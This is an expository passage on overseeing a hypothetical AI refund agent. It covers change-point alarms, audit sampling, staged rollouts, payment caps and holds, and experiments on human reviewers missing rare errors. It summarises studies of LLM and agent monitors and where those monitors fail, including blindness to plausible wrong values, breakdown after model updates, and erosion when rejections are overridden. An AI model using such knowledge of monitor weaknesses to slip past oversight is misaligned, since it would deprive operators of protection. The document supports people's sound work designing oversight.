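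Making false alarms rarer adds little delay to detection. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the interval between a CUSUM's false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to it. For the refund agent, making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 56 checks to the delay. Moustakides proved in 1986 that no other rule can beat CUSUM by Lorden's criterion if both error rates are known, according to *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026).

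The formula is accurate only when γ is very large, and 10,000 is not large enough for errors this rare. Direct calculation for the refund agent shows that a CUSUM with a threshold of about 5 has a false alarm every 10,000 checks and detects the fault after about 112 checks, half the 223 that the formula gives. With the threshold at 9.21, the average delay is about 215 checks, but false alarms are about 700,000 checks apart. The formula's estimate is therefore cautious for planning, but it is easy to compute and accurate to within an order of magnitude, as Brown recommends.

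The delay depends heavily on the error rates before and after the rise. By the same formula, a rise from 1% to 10% takes only 64 checks to detect. A rise from 10% to 14% adds as many wrong refunds as a rise from 1% to 5%, but takes 1,150 checks to detect, because the extra errors are harder to distinguish from the usual ones. Reducing ordinary slips therefore also makes faults easier to detect.

The company doesn't know p1 before the fault happens. If it tunes the CUSUM for 5% and the error rate rises only to 2%, the sum still tends to drift downward, and the alarm takes about 870 checks instead of 112. The company has to choose the smallest rise it wants to detect quickly and tune the CUSUM for that.

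### From checked refunds to days and dollars

Dividing the 223 checks by the number of checks per day gives the detection delay:

| Share checked | Checks per day | Days to alarm | Extra wrong refunds | Loss by alarm | Days between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,000 | 0.11 | 9 | $535 | 5 |
| 10% | 200 | 1.1 | 89 | $5,350 | 50 |
| 2% | 40 | 5.6 | 446 | $26,800 | 250 |

The day it takes to stop the agent adds $4,800 to each loss. Even with only 2% of refunds checked, the total loss is $31,600, compared with $105,600 under audits every 28 days. Choosing the best share to check is a separate calculation that depends on the cost of each check. As with customer reports, the loss before the alarm does not grow with refund volume if the share checked stays fixed.

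The rows are not quite comparable because γ is measured in checked items, not days. A false alarm every 10,000 checks means one every five days if the company checks everything, but only one every 250 days if it checks 2%. To get one every 250 days while checking everything, the company would have to set γ at 500,000. The alarm would then take about 318 checks, and the loss would rise from $535 to $763, a small increase for 50 times fewer false alarms.

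All these figures assume that each check reads the refund correctly. Suppose the checker misses one wrong refund in five and mistakenly flags 2% of the right ones. The share of flagged refunds then rises from 2.8% to 5.9% when the fault begins, which is a much weaker signal than a rise from 1% to 5%. The alarm takes 672 checks instead of 223, and if 2% of refunds are checked, the loss is about $80,700. Experiments have also measured how many errors human reviewers miss.

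The calculation also assumes that ordinary errors are independent. If a muddled customer record causes two wrong refunds, two such records close together can set off an alarm that would normally take four separate errors. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that companies should use alarms of this kind on language models in service, but warns that successive interactions depend on each other because users adapt to earlier answers and tools create feedback loops. Xie recommends looking for changes in how the system behaves given what came before, but does not test this approach. A company can at least measure how often its alarm would have sounded in past months when nothing was wrong, and use that to set the threshold.

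### What a run of correct refunds shows

After the engineers withdraw the bad update, they will want to confirm that the error rate has fallen again. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n independent checks is (1 − p)^n, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. So if they find no errors in n checks, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 3/n.

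Sixty checks without an error rule out an error rate of 5%, and at 40 checks a day they take a day and a half. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes 300 checks without an error, or seven and a half days. Most agents with a true error rate of 1% would fail that test, because 300 checks would find three errors on average.

Under this rule, rare, serious errors require the most checks. To show that the agent reveals another customer's data in fewer than one case in 10,000, the company would need 30,000 clean checks, which would take more than two years at 40 a day. If errors share a cause, even 30,000 checks are too few, because the effective sample size is smaller than the number of checks.

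### When the truth arrives late

Sometimes nobody can tell whether a decision was wrong until later. Suppose the agent refunds customers before they send their goods back, and the warehouse finds out 14 days later whether each parcel contained the right item. If a fault makes the agent accept false claims, it pays 80 extra wrong refunds a day for 14 days before the warehouse can identify the first one. This adds $67,200 to the loss, however good the monitor is.

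Checking more refunds then saves much less. If the company checks 2% of refunds, it loses $94,000 before the alarm goes off. Checking all of them takes 50 times as much work and reduces the loss only to about $67,700. The company would do better to look for an earlier sign, such as a jump in the number of claims or in their average value, even if that sign is less reliable than the warehouse's report.

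Medicine also needs to detect rising failure rates quickly. *CGR-CUSUM* (2022) compared several ways of monitoring implant failures at different hospitals. The pass/fail CUSUM detected problems about a year later than methods that use the exact time of each failure, because it counted only whether an implant had failed within one year. The faster methods respond when a few unlikely failures happen in quick succession. But they also flagged a very different set of hospitals, so a company that switches to an earlier signal should check that it is still detecting the same problem.

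### Alarms while a model is still writing

The theory gives a standard for judging real monitors. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied it to hallucinations, passages in which a language model makes things up. Itkin measured the delay between the start of a hallucination and the alarm in tokens, the words or pieces of words that models write in. The test used 2,700 generated texts, 943 of which contained at least one hallucination that people had marked. Itkin set the detectors' thresholds to allow an average of one false alarm per 100 tokens.

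Itkin estimated the divergence at 3.5 per token, so the theoretical minimum delay was ln 100 / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. The best detector, a neural network trained to score each token from 33 measurements, caught 24% or 30% of hallucinations, depending on how Itkin read its scores, and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch them. A simpler model that scored each token separately caught 40% but took about 18 tokens. When Itkin counted the delay for each missed hallucination as lasting to the end of the text, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens.

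These results allowed many false alarms. The texts were about 120 tokens long, so one false alarm per 100 tokens means more than one per text, even in texts without a hallucination. Itkin traced most of the gap between the detector and the floor to the quality of the score, which used less than a quarter of the information in the measurements. Neither recalibrating the score nor adding another measurement helped. The floor is an estimate, and a different method put it at 1.6 tokens.

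Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested monitors that stop a model partway through a wrong or harmful answer. A second model scores the answer as it is written, and the monitor stops it when the score falls below a threshold. They set the threshold using examples with known outcomes, so that the share of good answers the monitor stops should stay below a chosen limit. This simple monitor stayed within the limits they tried, which ranged from 5% to 50%.

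The share caught depended mostly on the second model. With a limit of about 30%, monitors caught more than 90% of a small model's wrong solutions to math problems when a specialized model did the scoring, but only about half when they relied on the small model's own confidence. For harmful content, the share caught was close to 100% with a scoring model trained for the task but stayed below 80% with a general-purpose one. Correct alarms on the math problems came about halfway through the solution. More complex monitors caught more of the wrong solutions, but later.

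For a refund agent, it makes little difference whether the alarm comes halfway through processing a refund or near the end, as long as it comes before the payment. False alarms are a bigger problem. If an agent gets 1,980 of 2,000 refunds right each day, a monitor with a 30% limit on false alarms could stop up to 594 of the correct ones.

### Alarms on agents

In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) monitored agents step by step for signs of trouble such as repeated actions, tool errors and uncertain wording. The monitor learned what normal runs look like and added up departures from them using a cumulative sum (CUSUM). The data covered 2,823 runs. In most of them, any failure was one Dubey had introduced on purpose. Thresholds allowed false alarms in about 5% of normal runs.

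The monitor detected 48% to 100% of agents stuck in loops, depending on the dataset, but at most 20% of cases where the agent had received the wrong document. In sample runs with introduced failures, the alarm came one step after the failure began. The CUSUM needs several steps to accumulate evidence, and many failures don't last that long. In a collection of runs from another project, 61% of failures ended within three steps. With the same 5% allowance for false alarms, the monitor detected only 4.8% of failures in that collection.

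Dubey then compared the monitor with fixed checks, which recalculate a total from the data the agent received. On the same runs, the monitor caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms on 11 of 63 good runs, or 17%. The recalculation caught 60% with no false alarms. Adding a check that the agent had made every required call raised the share caught to 96%. Dubey had designed the checks after looking at failures in those runs, but they still caught 93% of failures on 120 new runs, again with no false alarms. By the 3/n rule, zero false alarms in 63 good runs shows only that the false-alarm rate is below about 5%. The evidence is stronger for a third check, which tests whether a tool's output has a possible form and raised no false alarms in 1,825 normal runs. When this check raised an alarm, it almost always did so within one step.

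The difference in false alarms greatly affects how fast a monitor detects the fault. Suppose the refund company applied a check to every refund and fed the results into a CUSUM. By direct calculation, a check that catches 60% of errors without false alarms would need about 1.5 times as many refunds as a perfect check to reveal the fault. A check that catches 54% of errors but wrongly flags 17% of correct refunds would need about 17 times as many, because the share of refunds it flags would rise only from 17.4% to 18.9%.

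A monitor's average catch rate is a poor guide to whether it will catch a particular fault. An agent that misreads a 30-day return window as 90 days does not loop, hesitate or produce tool errors, and Dubey found that a monitor that watches only behavior cannot detect a plausible wrong value. A program that recalculates the days since purchase would catch every late refund the agent grants because of this mistake, if the program's author read the return policy correctly.

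### Monitors after an update

Faults often begin with an update, and an update can also make the monitor unreliable. Dubey calibrated a monitor on runs of a Qwen model and used it unchanged on a Llama model doing the same tasks. It raised false alarms on 75% of normal runs and ranked failures above normal runs barely more often than chance. After Dubey recalibrated it on the Llama model's own runs, it ranked failures above normal runs 88.5% of the time. A company that updates its agent therefore has to collect normal runs from the new version before it can trust the monitor, and it needs other protection until then.

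Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, found the same problem in robots. They replayed 434 recorded runs of robot arms controlled by four AI models, with unannounced switches to a new task and a new version of the model. They measured how often a monitor gave a failing run a higher risk score than a successful one, where 50% is chance. A monitor that did not change scored 62% before the switch and 53.6% after it. One that adjusted itself after each run, based on whether the run had succeeded, averaged 65.6%. In the first ten runs after a switch, the two monitors scored the same, so the adjustment did not help when a bad update would first do damage.

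In simulation, the self-adjusting monitor's false-alarm rate was 8% to 9% against a target of 10%, but 19% to 37% when the lighting and the objects changed together. On the main set of simulated tasks, it raised an alarm on 48% of failing runs before the time at which the fastest successful run had finished, compared with 39% for the fixed monitor. Jadhav and colleagues point out that an alarm this early may still come too late to prevent the failure. For the real robots, they had too few runs to set a threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate, and they reported no false-alarm rate.

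### What recorded and simulated runs cannot show

An alarm can't change the outcome of a recorded run, but in live use, someone who stops a run at the alarm never learns whether it would have failed. The company then cannot tell a correct alarm from a false one, and a monitor that learns from outcomes loses those that would be most useful for learning. Jadhav and colleagues also note that real outcomes can be late, wrong or missing. They tested all of these conditions, but only by replaying recorded runs.

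The recorded tests also don't measure how quickly people respond to an alarm, because none of these experiments included a person who had to act on one. Staff who have seen a false alarm every five days for a year may leave the next alarm until the morning. At 80 extra wrong refunds a day, a 12-hour wait costs $2,400.

Introduced failures may be easier to detect than natural ones. Dubey collected 30 runs with no introduced failures, 11 of which went wrong anyway. The step-by-step monitor caught only one of the three runs in which the agent made up a figure. It also raised false alarms on 36% of the normal runs, even after recalibration for the conditions of those 30 runs.

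Failures are also far more common in test data than in most services. Hallucinations appeared in 35% of Itkin's texts, while the refund agent gets 1% of its refunds wrong on a normal day. At that rate, a monitor that catches 54% of errors and flags 17% of correct work would flag about 11 wrong refunds a day and about 340 correct ones. A reviewer would have to check about 30 flagged refunds to find each error.

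## When a human check is worth its cost, and where to put it

A statistical alarm for the refund agent works only if someone regularly checks refunds, and each check costs $1.50. The company must decide how many refunds a person should check, and whether to check them before or after payment. Factories faced the same choice with parts from their suppliers, and the statistician W. Edwards Deming gave them a simple rule.

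### Deming's all-or-none rule

Deming (1989), in *Calidad, productividad y competitividad*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*, compared the cost of inspecting one incoming part, k1, with the cost of taking apart, repairing and retesting a product that contains a defective part, k2. The factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is above k1/k2, and none if it is below. Inspecting half the parts costs exactly halfway between inspecting all and inspecting none, so one of those two policies is always at least as cheap.

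SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) works through two of Deming's examples. A television maker paid $0.30 to test each integrated circuit, and a bad circuit cost $30 to fix in a finished television. Testing would therefore have broken even if 1% of circuits were defective, but only 0.015% were. The company tested them all anyway, which wasted almost $18 on each 60-circuit television. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500. The break-even error rate was 0.05% and the actual rate was 0.1%, so checking every transaction was cheapest.

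This version of the rule requires a process in statistical control, which means that defects occur independently and at a stable rate. A sample then gives no information about the parts nobody inspected. Deming attributes the defects of such a process to common causes, which are part of its normal working, as opposed to special causes, such as a broken machine. This is close to the distinction between slips and faults. If the defect rate varies from batch to batch, Deming recommends skipping inspection only when even the worst batch is below break-even. He also warns against skipping inspection because the rate is unknown, and expects the factory to keep testing small samples so that it notices if the rate rises.

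Papadakis, a specialist in manufacturing inspection, applied the rule to several industrial cases in 1985 and found that full inspection saved money where the rule called for it. In several of these cases, full inspection remained necessary indefinitely, although Deming had hoped that factories would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting every item. A company that introduces prior approval as a temporary measure should allow for the possibility that it will last.

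### Prior approval by a reviewer who misses errors

Deming's rule assumes that inspection finds every defect, but people who review refunds will miss some. Without a check, the expected cost of errors is p × c per refund. With prior approval, the company pays k for the check and still loses p × (1 − q) × c on the errors the reviewer misses. The check is worth its cost when:

p × q × c > k

Suppose reviewers catch 70% of wrong refunds. If a check costs $1.50 and an error costs $60, checking is worth its cost when more than 1.50 / (0.7 × 60), or 3.6%, of refunds are wrong. On a normal day, when 1% are wrong, each check saves $0.42 on average. Checking every refund for a year would cost $1,095,000 and prevent $306,600 in losses from ordinary errors. During the fault, when 5% are wrong, each check saves $2.10 on average, which is $0.60 more than it costs. Requiring approval before each refund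 would therefore be worth the cost during the day it takes the engineers to withdraw the bad update, if the company could find enough reviewers at short notice.

The rule uses a constant catch rate, although experiments show that the rate varies with review conditions. It also leaves out correct refunds that reviewers refuse by mistake. If reviewers refuse 1% of correct refunds and each such refusal causes $20 of extra work, the break-even error rate rises from 3.6% to 4.0%.

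The cost of an error is often the hardest number to find. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017), a post on Michel Baudin's blog, accepts the logic of Deming's formula but points out that most of the cost of a defective part is damage to the manufacturer's reputation, which is hard to quantify. For the refund agent, the cost of a wrong refusal is harder to estimate than that of an overpayment, because an overpayment costs roughly the amount of the refund, while a wrong refusal may drive a customer away. If the loss averages $300 per wrong refusal, the break-even error rate for refusals is 0.7%. The company should then have a person check every refusal, but not every payment.

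### Choosing which refunds to check

The all-or-none rule applies to refunds that look alike. When a company can tell in advance that some refunds are riskier or more expensive, it should apply the break-even rule to each group separately. Suppose a wrong refund costs its full amount and 1% of refunds are wrong, regardless of size. Prior approval is then worth its cost for refunds above about $214, because 1% × 70% × $214 is about $1.50. If large claims attract more fraud and 2% of them are wrong, the threshold falls to about $107.

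An automatic monitor can also select refunds for review. *On the costs and profit of software defect prediction* (2019) derives conditions for a similar problem, in which programmers inspect only the parts of a program that a model predicts are defective. This saves money compared with no inspection only if it prevents losses greater than the cost of the inspections and of building and running the model. It saves money compared with inspecting everything only if the defects it misses cost less than inspecting the rest of the program would.

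Dubey's step-by-step monitor fails the first of these tests. Only about 3% of the refunds it flagged would be wrong, which is below the break-even rate of 3.6%, so the company would lose money by reviewing them. If the monitor flagged 5% of correct refunds instead of 17%, the share of flagged refunds that were wrong would rise to 9.8%, and each $1.50 review would save an average of $4.13.

### The best share to audit

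By the break-even rule, the company should not check ordinary $60 refunds one by one at an error rate of 1%. But a check can also help reveal a fault, which prevents errors on refunds that nobody checks. This benefit, which the rule leaves out, is the main reason to audit a sample.

Let s be the share of refunds that a person checks after payment. The agent handles 730,000 requests a year, so the checks cost $1,095,000 × s. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 1% to 5% takes about 223 checks, during which the agent handles 223/s requests. Four percent of those are extra errors at $60 each, which comes to $535/s per fault, or $2,141/s for four faults a year. Checking more refunds increases the first cost and reduces the second:

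| Share checked | Cost of checks per year | Loss before detection per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $11,000 | $214,100 | $225,000 |
| 2% | $21,900 | $107,000 | $128,900 |
| 4.4% | $48,400 | $48,400 | $96,800 |
| 10% | $109,500 | $21,400 | $130,900 |
| 100% | $1,095,000 | $2,100 | $1,097,100 |

If the two costs are multiplied together, s cancels out, so their product is the same for every share. When two numbers have a fixed product, their sum is smallest when they are equal. The best share is therefore the one at which the company spends as much on checks as it loses before detection:

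s = √[F × n × (p1 − p0) × c / (365 × v × k)]

F is the number of faults per year and n is the number of checks needed to detect one. For the refund agent, the best share to check is 4.4%, or about 88 checks a day, and detecting a fault takes about 2.5 days. The total cost is about $116,000 a year, including the $19,200 lost while the engineers stop the agent. With audits every 28 days, the company loses $422,400 a year.

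Because of the square root, the company does not need accurate inputs. If faults were four times as frequent, the best share would only double. If the company checked half or twice the best share, its total cost would rise by 25%. When volume grows a hundredfold, the best share falls to a tenth of its earlier value and the number of checks rises tenfold, so oversight costs less per refund.

Smaller faults justify checking a larger share. A rise from 1% to 2% adds 20 wrong refunds a day, but detecting it takes about 2,350 checks by the same approximation, even with an alarm tuned for it. At any given share, the company loses more than two and a half times as much before detecting this fault as before detecting a rise to 5%. If all four faults were this small, the best share would be 7.2%.

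### Duncan's model

The method of balancing the cost of checks against the cost of late detection comes from industrial statistics. According to *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024), Duncan's 1956 model was the first cost model for a control chart. A control chart plots results from samples and signals when one falls outside set limits. Duncan studied a process whose average shifts at random times, and showed how to choose the sample size, the interval between samples and the limits to bring average net income close to its maximum. Like the refund agent, the process keeps running while someone searches for the cause. Duncan left out the cost of repairs because the factory would have to make them with or without a chart.

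In *An Algorithm for the Determination of the Economic Design of X-Charts*, Goel, Jain and Wu (1968) later found the model's exact optimum and examined how much the cost changes when the design differs from it. In *Economic Design of Fraction Defective Control Charts*, Montgomery, Heikes and Mance (1975) adapted the approach to the share of defective items, which is the closest equivalent to an agent's error rate. Their model adds up the costs of sampling, investigating alarms and producing defective items, and allows for several kinds of fault.

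In *The Bayesian process control with multiple assignable causes* (2012), the best interval between samples grows with the cost of a sample, and becomes arbitrarily short when samples are free. The same reasoning connects auditing to Deming's rule. If the company checks its sample before payment instead of after, each check with a 70% catch rate prevents $0.42 of errors on a normal day, so its net cost falls from $1.50 to $1.08. If the net cost falls to zero, checks are effectively free and the company should check everything. This happens when p × q × c equals k, which is the break-even point for prior approval.

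### What the square-root rule leaves out

The square-root rule leaves out the cost of false alarms. With one false alarm per 10,000 checks, a $500 investigation adds $0.05 to the cost of each check, and the best share to check barely changes. If the company instead halts the agent for a day after every alarm and pays staff $10,000 to handle the requests, this adds $1 per check, and the best share falls to 3.4%. The time it takes to stop the agent after detecting a fault doesn't affect the best share, because a one-day delay loses $4,800 however the company detected the fault.

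Reviewers' mistakes also raise the best share to check. If reviewers find 70% of errors and never flag a correct refund, detection takes about 321 checks and the best share is 5.3%. With the less reliable checker, who needs 672 checks, the best share is 7.7%, and the cost of checks and late detection rises from $96,800 to about $168,000 a year.

Unlike a statistical alarm, which uses only the number of errors, a person can also see why a refund was wrong. The misread return window affects one refund in 25, so a reviewer who recognizes it the first time it appears needs only 25 checks on average. The best share of refunds to check would then be 1.5%, and checks and late detection together would cost $32,400 a year. It is therefore worth having reviewers record a reason for every error and having someone look for reasons that recur.

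### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, which engineers call canarying, a new version handles a small part of the work until someone has assessed it. According to Google's *Canarying Releases*, changes to programs and settings trigger a majority of incidents in the company's services. In its worked example, a new version that fails on 20% of requests receives only 5% of the traffic, so 1% of all requests fail.

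Google assumes that detecting the defect and going back to the old version takes about as long as it would in a full release, so the damage falls in proportion to the traffic, by a factor of 20. The assumption is reasonable for a busy web service, where a computer registers every failed request. If 1% of requests normally fail, Lorden's formula gives about 22 requests to detect a rise to 20%. A service with 1,000 requests a minute would send that many to the new version in under half a minute. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a system that evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day at Google and in practice needs at least five minutes of data. At 1,000 requests a minute, that minimum determines the delay, and the size of the stage hardly affects it.

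The refund agent has far fewer requests and smaller changes in its error rate, so the number of checks determines the delay. With a 5% stage, the new version handles 100 requests a day:

| Release and share checked | Cost of checks per day | Time to detection | Loss before detection | Loss while stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release, 4.4% | $133 | 2.5 days | $12,100 | $4,800 |
| Full release, 100% | $3,000 | 2.7 hours | $535 | $4,800 |
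| 5% stage, 4.4% | $7 | 50 days | $12,100 | $240 |
| 5% stage, 100% | $150 | 2.2 days | $535 | $240 |

The small stage helps because the company can check every refund in it for $150 a day, and because less money is lost while the engineers withdraw the version. If the company checked 4.4% of refunds with or without the small stage, the stage would not reduce the loss before detection. Wrong refunds would arrive at a twentieth of the rate, but the fault would take 20 times as long to detect.

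A trial also has to end if nothing goes wrong. Suppose reviewers check the first 300 refunds by each new version, and the company withdraws the version if they find eight or more errors. If the checks are accurate, the company will withdraw about 98% of versions with a 5% error rate and only about 1% of versions with a 1% error rate. Each trial takes three days and costs $450. With an update every two weeks, the trials cost $11,700 a year, and four faulty versions would lose about another $2,500 before the company withdrew them. The total is much less than the $116,000 for audits alone, but the company still needs some audits for faults that arise without an update, such as when a supplier changes its data format.

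Google advises matching a trial's length to the pace of releases and running only one trial at a time. If the refund company released an update every day, it would have to give each new version 15% of the requests to complete 300 checks before the next release. The trial should also include a representative mix of requests. It won't catch an agent that misreads the return window if every customer in the trial bought their goods within the last 30 days.

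The company needs separate error counts for the old and new versions, because an extra 0.2 percentage points in the overall rate would be hard to see. It should compare the versions over the same days, since a difference between this week and last week could come from a holiday instead of the update. It should also keep each customer on one version. Otherwise, a customer wrongly refused by the new version may try again and reach the old one, and the two sets of results would affect each other.

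Automatic assessment can weaken over time if people override it. Google's system for assessing releases learns what is normal for each service. Davidovič and Beyer warn that if engineers keep retrying a release it has rejected, the system will eventually treat the dangerous behavior as normal and stop rejecting the release.

### Hard caps, holding periods and reversibility

Nobody can review a single destructive action between its start and its effect, and a fault that starts on a Friday night may continue until Monday. A company can limit the loss by restricting what the agent can do or by delaying the effects of its actions.

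A hard cap halts the agent when it reaches a limit on the number or value of payments. Suppose the agent normally pays out up to $120,000 a day and the company sets the cap at $150,000. If an update makes the agent pay every refund twice, the agent halts after paying $150,000, half of which is duplicates. The company loses $75,000, compared with $360,000 over a three-day weekend without a cap. The loss stays at $75,000 only if the agent remains halted until a person restarts it. If the count resets at midnight and the agent resumes by itself, the company loses $75,000 on each of the three days.

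The misread return window would never trigger the same cap, because it adds only $4,800 a day. Hard caps protect against large, sudden losses, but the company still needs audits to catch slow ones. A low cap also stops the agent on busy days when nothing is wrong, so the company should look at its past peaks before setting one.

A holding period delays each payment after the agent has approved it. With a 4.4% audit rate, the fault lasts about 3.5 days and costs $16,900. If every payment waits three days and engineers can cancel those still waiting, the company loses only the refunds approved in the first half day, or about $2,500. The average loss is somewhat higher, because detection sometimes takes much longer than 2.5 days. With audits every 28 days, a three-day hold saves only $14,400 of the $105,600 loss. Holding periods are therefore most useful to a company that already detects faults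 quickly.

A hold can also prevent the losses that build up while the company waits to learn whether its decisions were right. If the warehouse takes 14 days to confirm what a customer sent back, the company can approve the refund at once but pay it only after that confirmation. Honest customers then wait two weeks for their money, which may cost the company more in lost business than it saves. The company could instead hold refunds only for new customers or only for large claims.

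Reversible actions need less advance checking. If the agent issues store credit and the company can cancel 80% of wrong credits before customers spend them, the average cost of an error falls from $60 to $12. The fault then costs $21,120 instead of $105,600, and the break-even error rate for prior approval rises from 3.6% to 17.9%. The company could check credits in later audits and focus its reviewers on cash payments.

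Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* bases the strength of controls on an action's stakes and reversibility and on what the agent is able to do. It lists starting financial transactions, deleting data and sending communications as irreversible, and acting in a test environment as reversible. It recommends controls before an action, during it and across several steps, but acknowledges that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents. Its categories of action are useful for a first sorting of an agent's powers but too broad for setting a budget, since a $10 refund and a $10 million transfer are both financial transactions.

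### When to take back control

So far, we have assumed that the agent's errors come at a constant rate before and during a fault. But in long tasks, one error can cause others. A coding agent that misreads a test result may edit the wrong file and then misread the effects of that edit. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models a supervisor who switches a project between a human assisted by AI and an AI that works alone.

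In the model, incidents follow a Hawkes process, in which each incident raises the rate of further incidents and the effect fades with time. The supervisor sees the project's quality and past incidents, and chooses how urgently to change who is in control. While the human is in control, the supervisor also chooses how to do the work and how much effort to spend on checking, which makes one incident less likely to cause another. The supervisor aims to maximize the project's value minus the costs of operation, checking, risk and each change of control.

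Yan and colleagues trained a program on simulated projects to make these choices. Its results were scored in units that do not correspond to money, with higher scores being better. When the AI began in control, the program scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in control throughout. When the human began in control, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for leaving the human in control throughout. A version without a memory of when incidents had happened scored −97.2 when the human began in control, which was worse than never handing over. The same kind of memory did not help two other learning methods.

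The best amount of human control depended heavily on the assumptions. When the AI began in control, the human was in charge 0.9% of the time if incidents had half the usual tendency to cause others, and 73.6% of the time if they had one and a half times that tendency. Raising the fixed cost of human work from 75% to 125% of its usual value reduced the human's share from 76.0% to 13.7%. Deming's rule is similarly sensitive, because near the break-even point a small change in cost can move all of the work from one policy to the other. A company would need good estimates of the fixed cost of human work and of incidents' tendency to cause others before relying on such a model to assign staff.

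The evidence for the model's central assumption is preliminary. In records of real coding sessions, using past incidents improved predictions of later ones, but the test sessions contained only 52 incidents, and Yan and colleagues describe their labels as provisional. A second dataset of 950 agent runs gave a similar result. The simulation assumes that human checking stops one incident from leading to others, which neither dataset shows.

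In the model, the supervisor also sees every incident immediately. Yan and colleagues leave detection delay to future work and suggest it might make sustained supervision more valuable. For the refund agent, delay is most of the problem. Its wrong refunds also come from one misread rule and do not cause each other, so a pause after an error would not lower the error rate. The model is better suited to long projects in which an agent builds on its own earlier work. Even there, it does not cover emergency stops, because changes of control happen after a random delay. Yan and colleagues treat restricted permissions as the first line of defense.

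### Decisions that may require a person at any cost

All of these calculations compare the cost of a check with the money it saves. Many people think this is the wrong comparison for some decisions, such as whether to dismiss an employee, refuse someone welfare benefits or send someone to prison. They think the person affected is entitled to have a human consider the case, whatever the check costs. Some laws require human involvement in such decisions.

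The costs and savings of removing a human check go to different people. If a welfare office saves $1.50 per case by removing a check, it keeps the money, while a few applicants go without money for rent. An average over all cases can show a gain even though those applicants never agreed to bear the loss.

A company or public office can answer part of this argument by counting the harm to the person affected as well as its own losses. If wrongly stopping someone's benefits does $5,000 of harm, a $1.50 check that catches 70% of errors is worth its cost at any error rate above about 0.04%. But under the formula, a sufficiently accurate system would still go unchecked, and small savings for many people could still outweigh a disaster for one.

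The objection also has a form that does not depend on errors. Someone who loses a job may want to explain circumstances that no rule anticipated, hear reasons from a person who understands them, and know who is responsible. A program might reach the right decision without giving the employee any of these. If people are owed these things, even a system that makes no errors would wrong those it decides about, and no value of c can represent that wrong.

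The better reply is to require human judgment for certain decisions, whatever it costs, and use the cost rules for everything else. A refund company might require a person to decide whether to accuse a customer of fraud, and audit 4.4% of ordinary refunds. A reviewer who approves an accusation every 20 seconds without reading the file does not give the customer the protection the requirement was meant to provide, so the company can still use the cost rules to work out how many reviewers it needs for each to have enough time.

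This leaves open which decisions belong in the reserved group and whether the person must be involved from the start. An office with few reviewers might help more people if the reviewers heard appeals thoroughly than if they glanced at every case beforehand. But an appeal protects only those who know something went wrong and have the time and confidence to challenge it. People in serious difficulty may be the least likely to appeal.

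Disagreement over human checks is hardest to resolve when people are less accurate than the system. Suppose an office decides 10,000 cases a year, and the system gets 1% of them wrong where people would get 3% wrong. Requiring a person to decide every case would give 200 more applicants the wrong result each year. Defenders of the requirement can answer that all 10,000 applicants would receive the consideration they are owed. The 200 might reasonably reply that they would have preferred the right decision. Estimates of expected cost cannot settle which claim is stronger.

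## What human reviewers catch in experiments

The break-even rule for prior approval used a fixed catch rate of 70%. In experiments, people catch anywhere from under 10% to over 90% of errors, depending on how rare the errors are, what kind they are and what evidence the reviewer looks at. The oldest of these experiments tested people searching images for rare objects, and the newest tested people supervising AI agents.

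### Rare errors

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in pictures of overlapping objects, somewhat like X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did. They missed 16% when one picture in ten contained a tool, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*.

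A reviewer who checks an agent that is usually right has the same difficulty. Suppose these figures applied to refunds and engineers cut the agent's error rate from 10% to 1%. Out of 1,000 refunds, wrong ones would fall tenfold, from 100 to 10, but those the reviewer misses would fall only from 16 to 3.

People also seem more likely to miss a target when its particular kind is rare, not only when targets are rare overall. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players searched luggage for 78 kinds of forbidden item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A refund reviewer who is good at spotting late claims may therefore still miss the one case in 10,000 in which the agent reveals another customer's data.

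Fleck and Mitroff argued in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) that many of these misses come from haste. They gave 20 young adults a similar search and let half press a key to reverse their previous answer. When 2% of pictures contained a target, the group with the key missed 10% of targets and the group without it missed 31%. The group with the key had missed 27% before corrections, so people often realized their mistake just after answering. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity was unlikely to explain why radiologists miss tumors, because radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image and the participants had spent less than three seconds.

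Later evidence from a hospital counts against that conclusion. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013, *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists. They spread the images over nine months, so that only about 1% of all the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 images in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six in the laboratory. The two settings differed in other ways too, but the radiologists should have had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

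Some experiments find that people do not miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, this was true even of novices looking for lesions, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The shift was larger in smaller studies, so selective publication may have inflated the average. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

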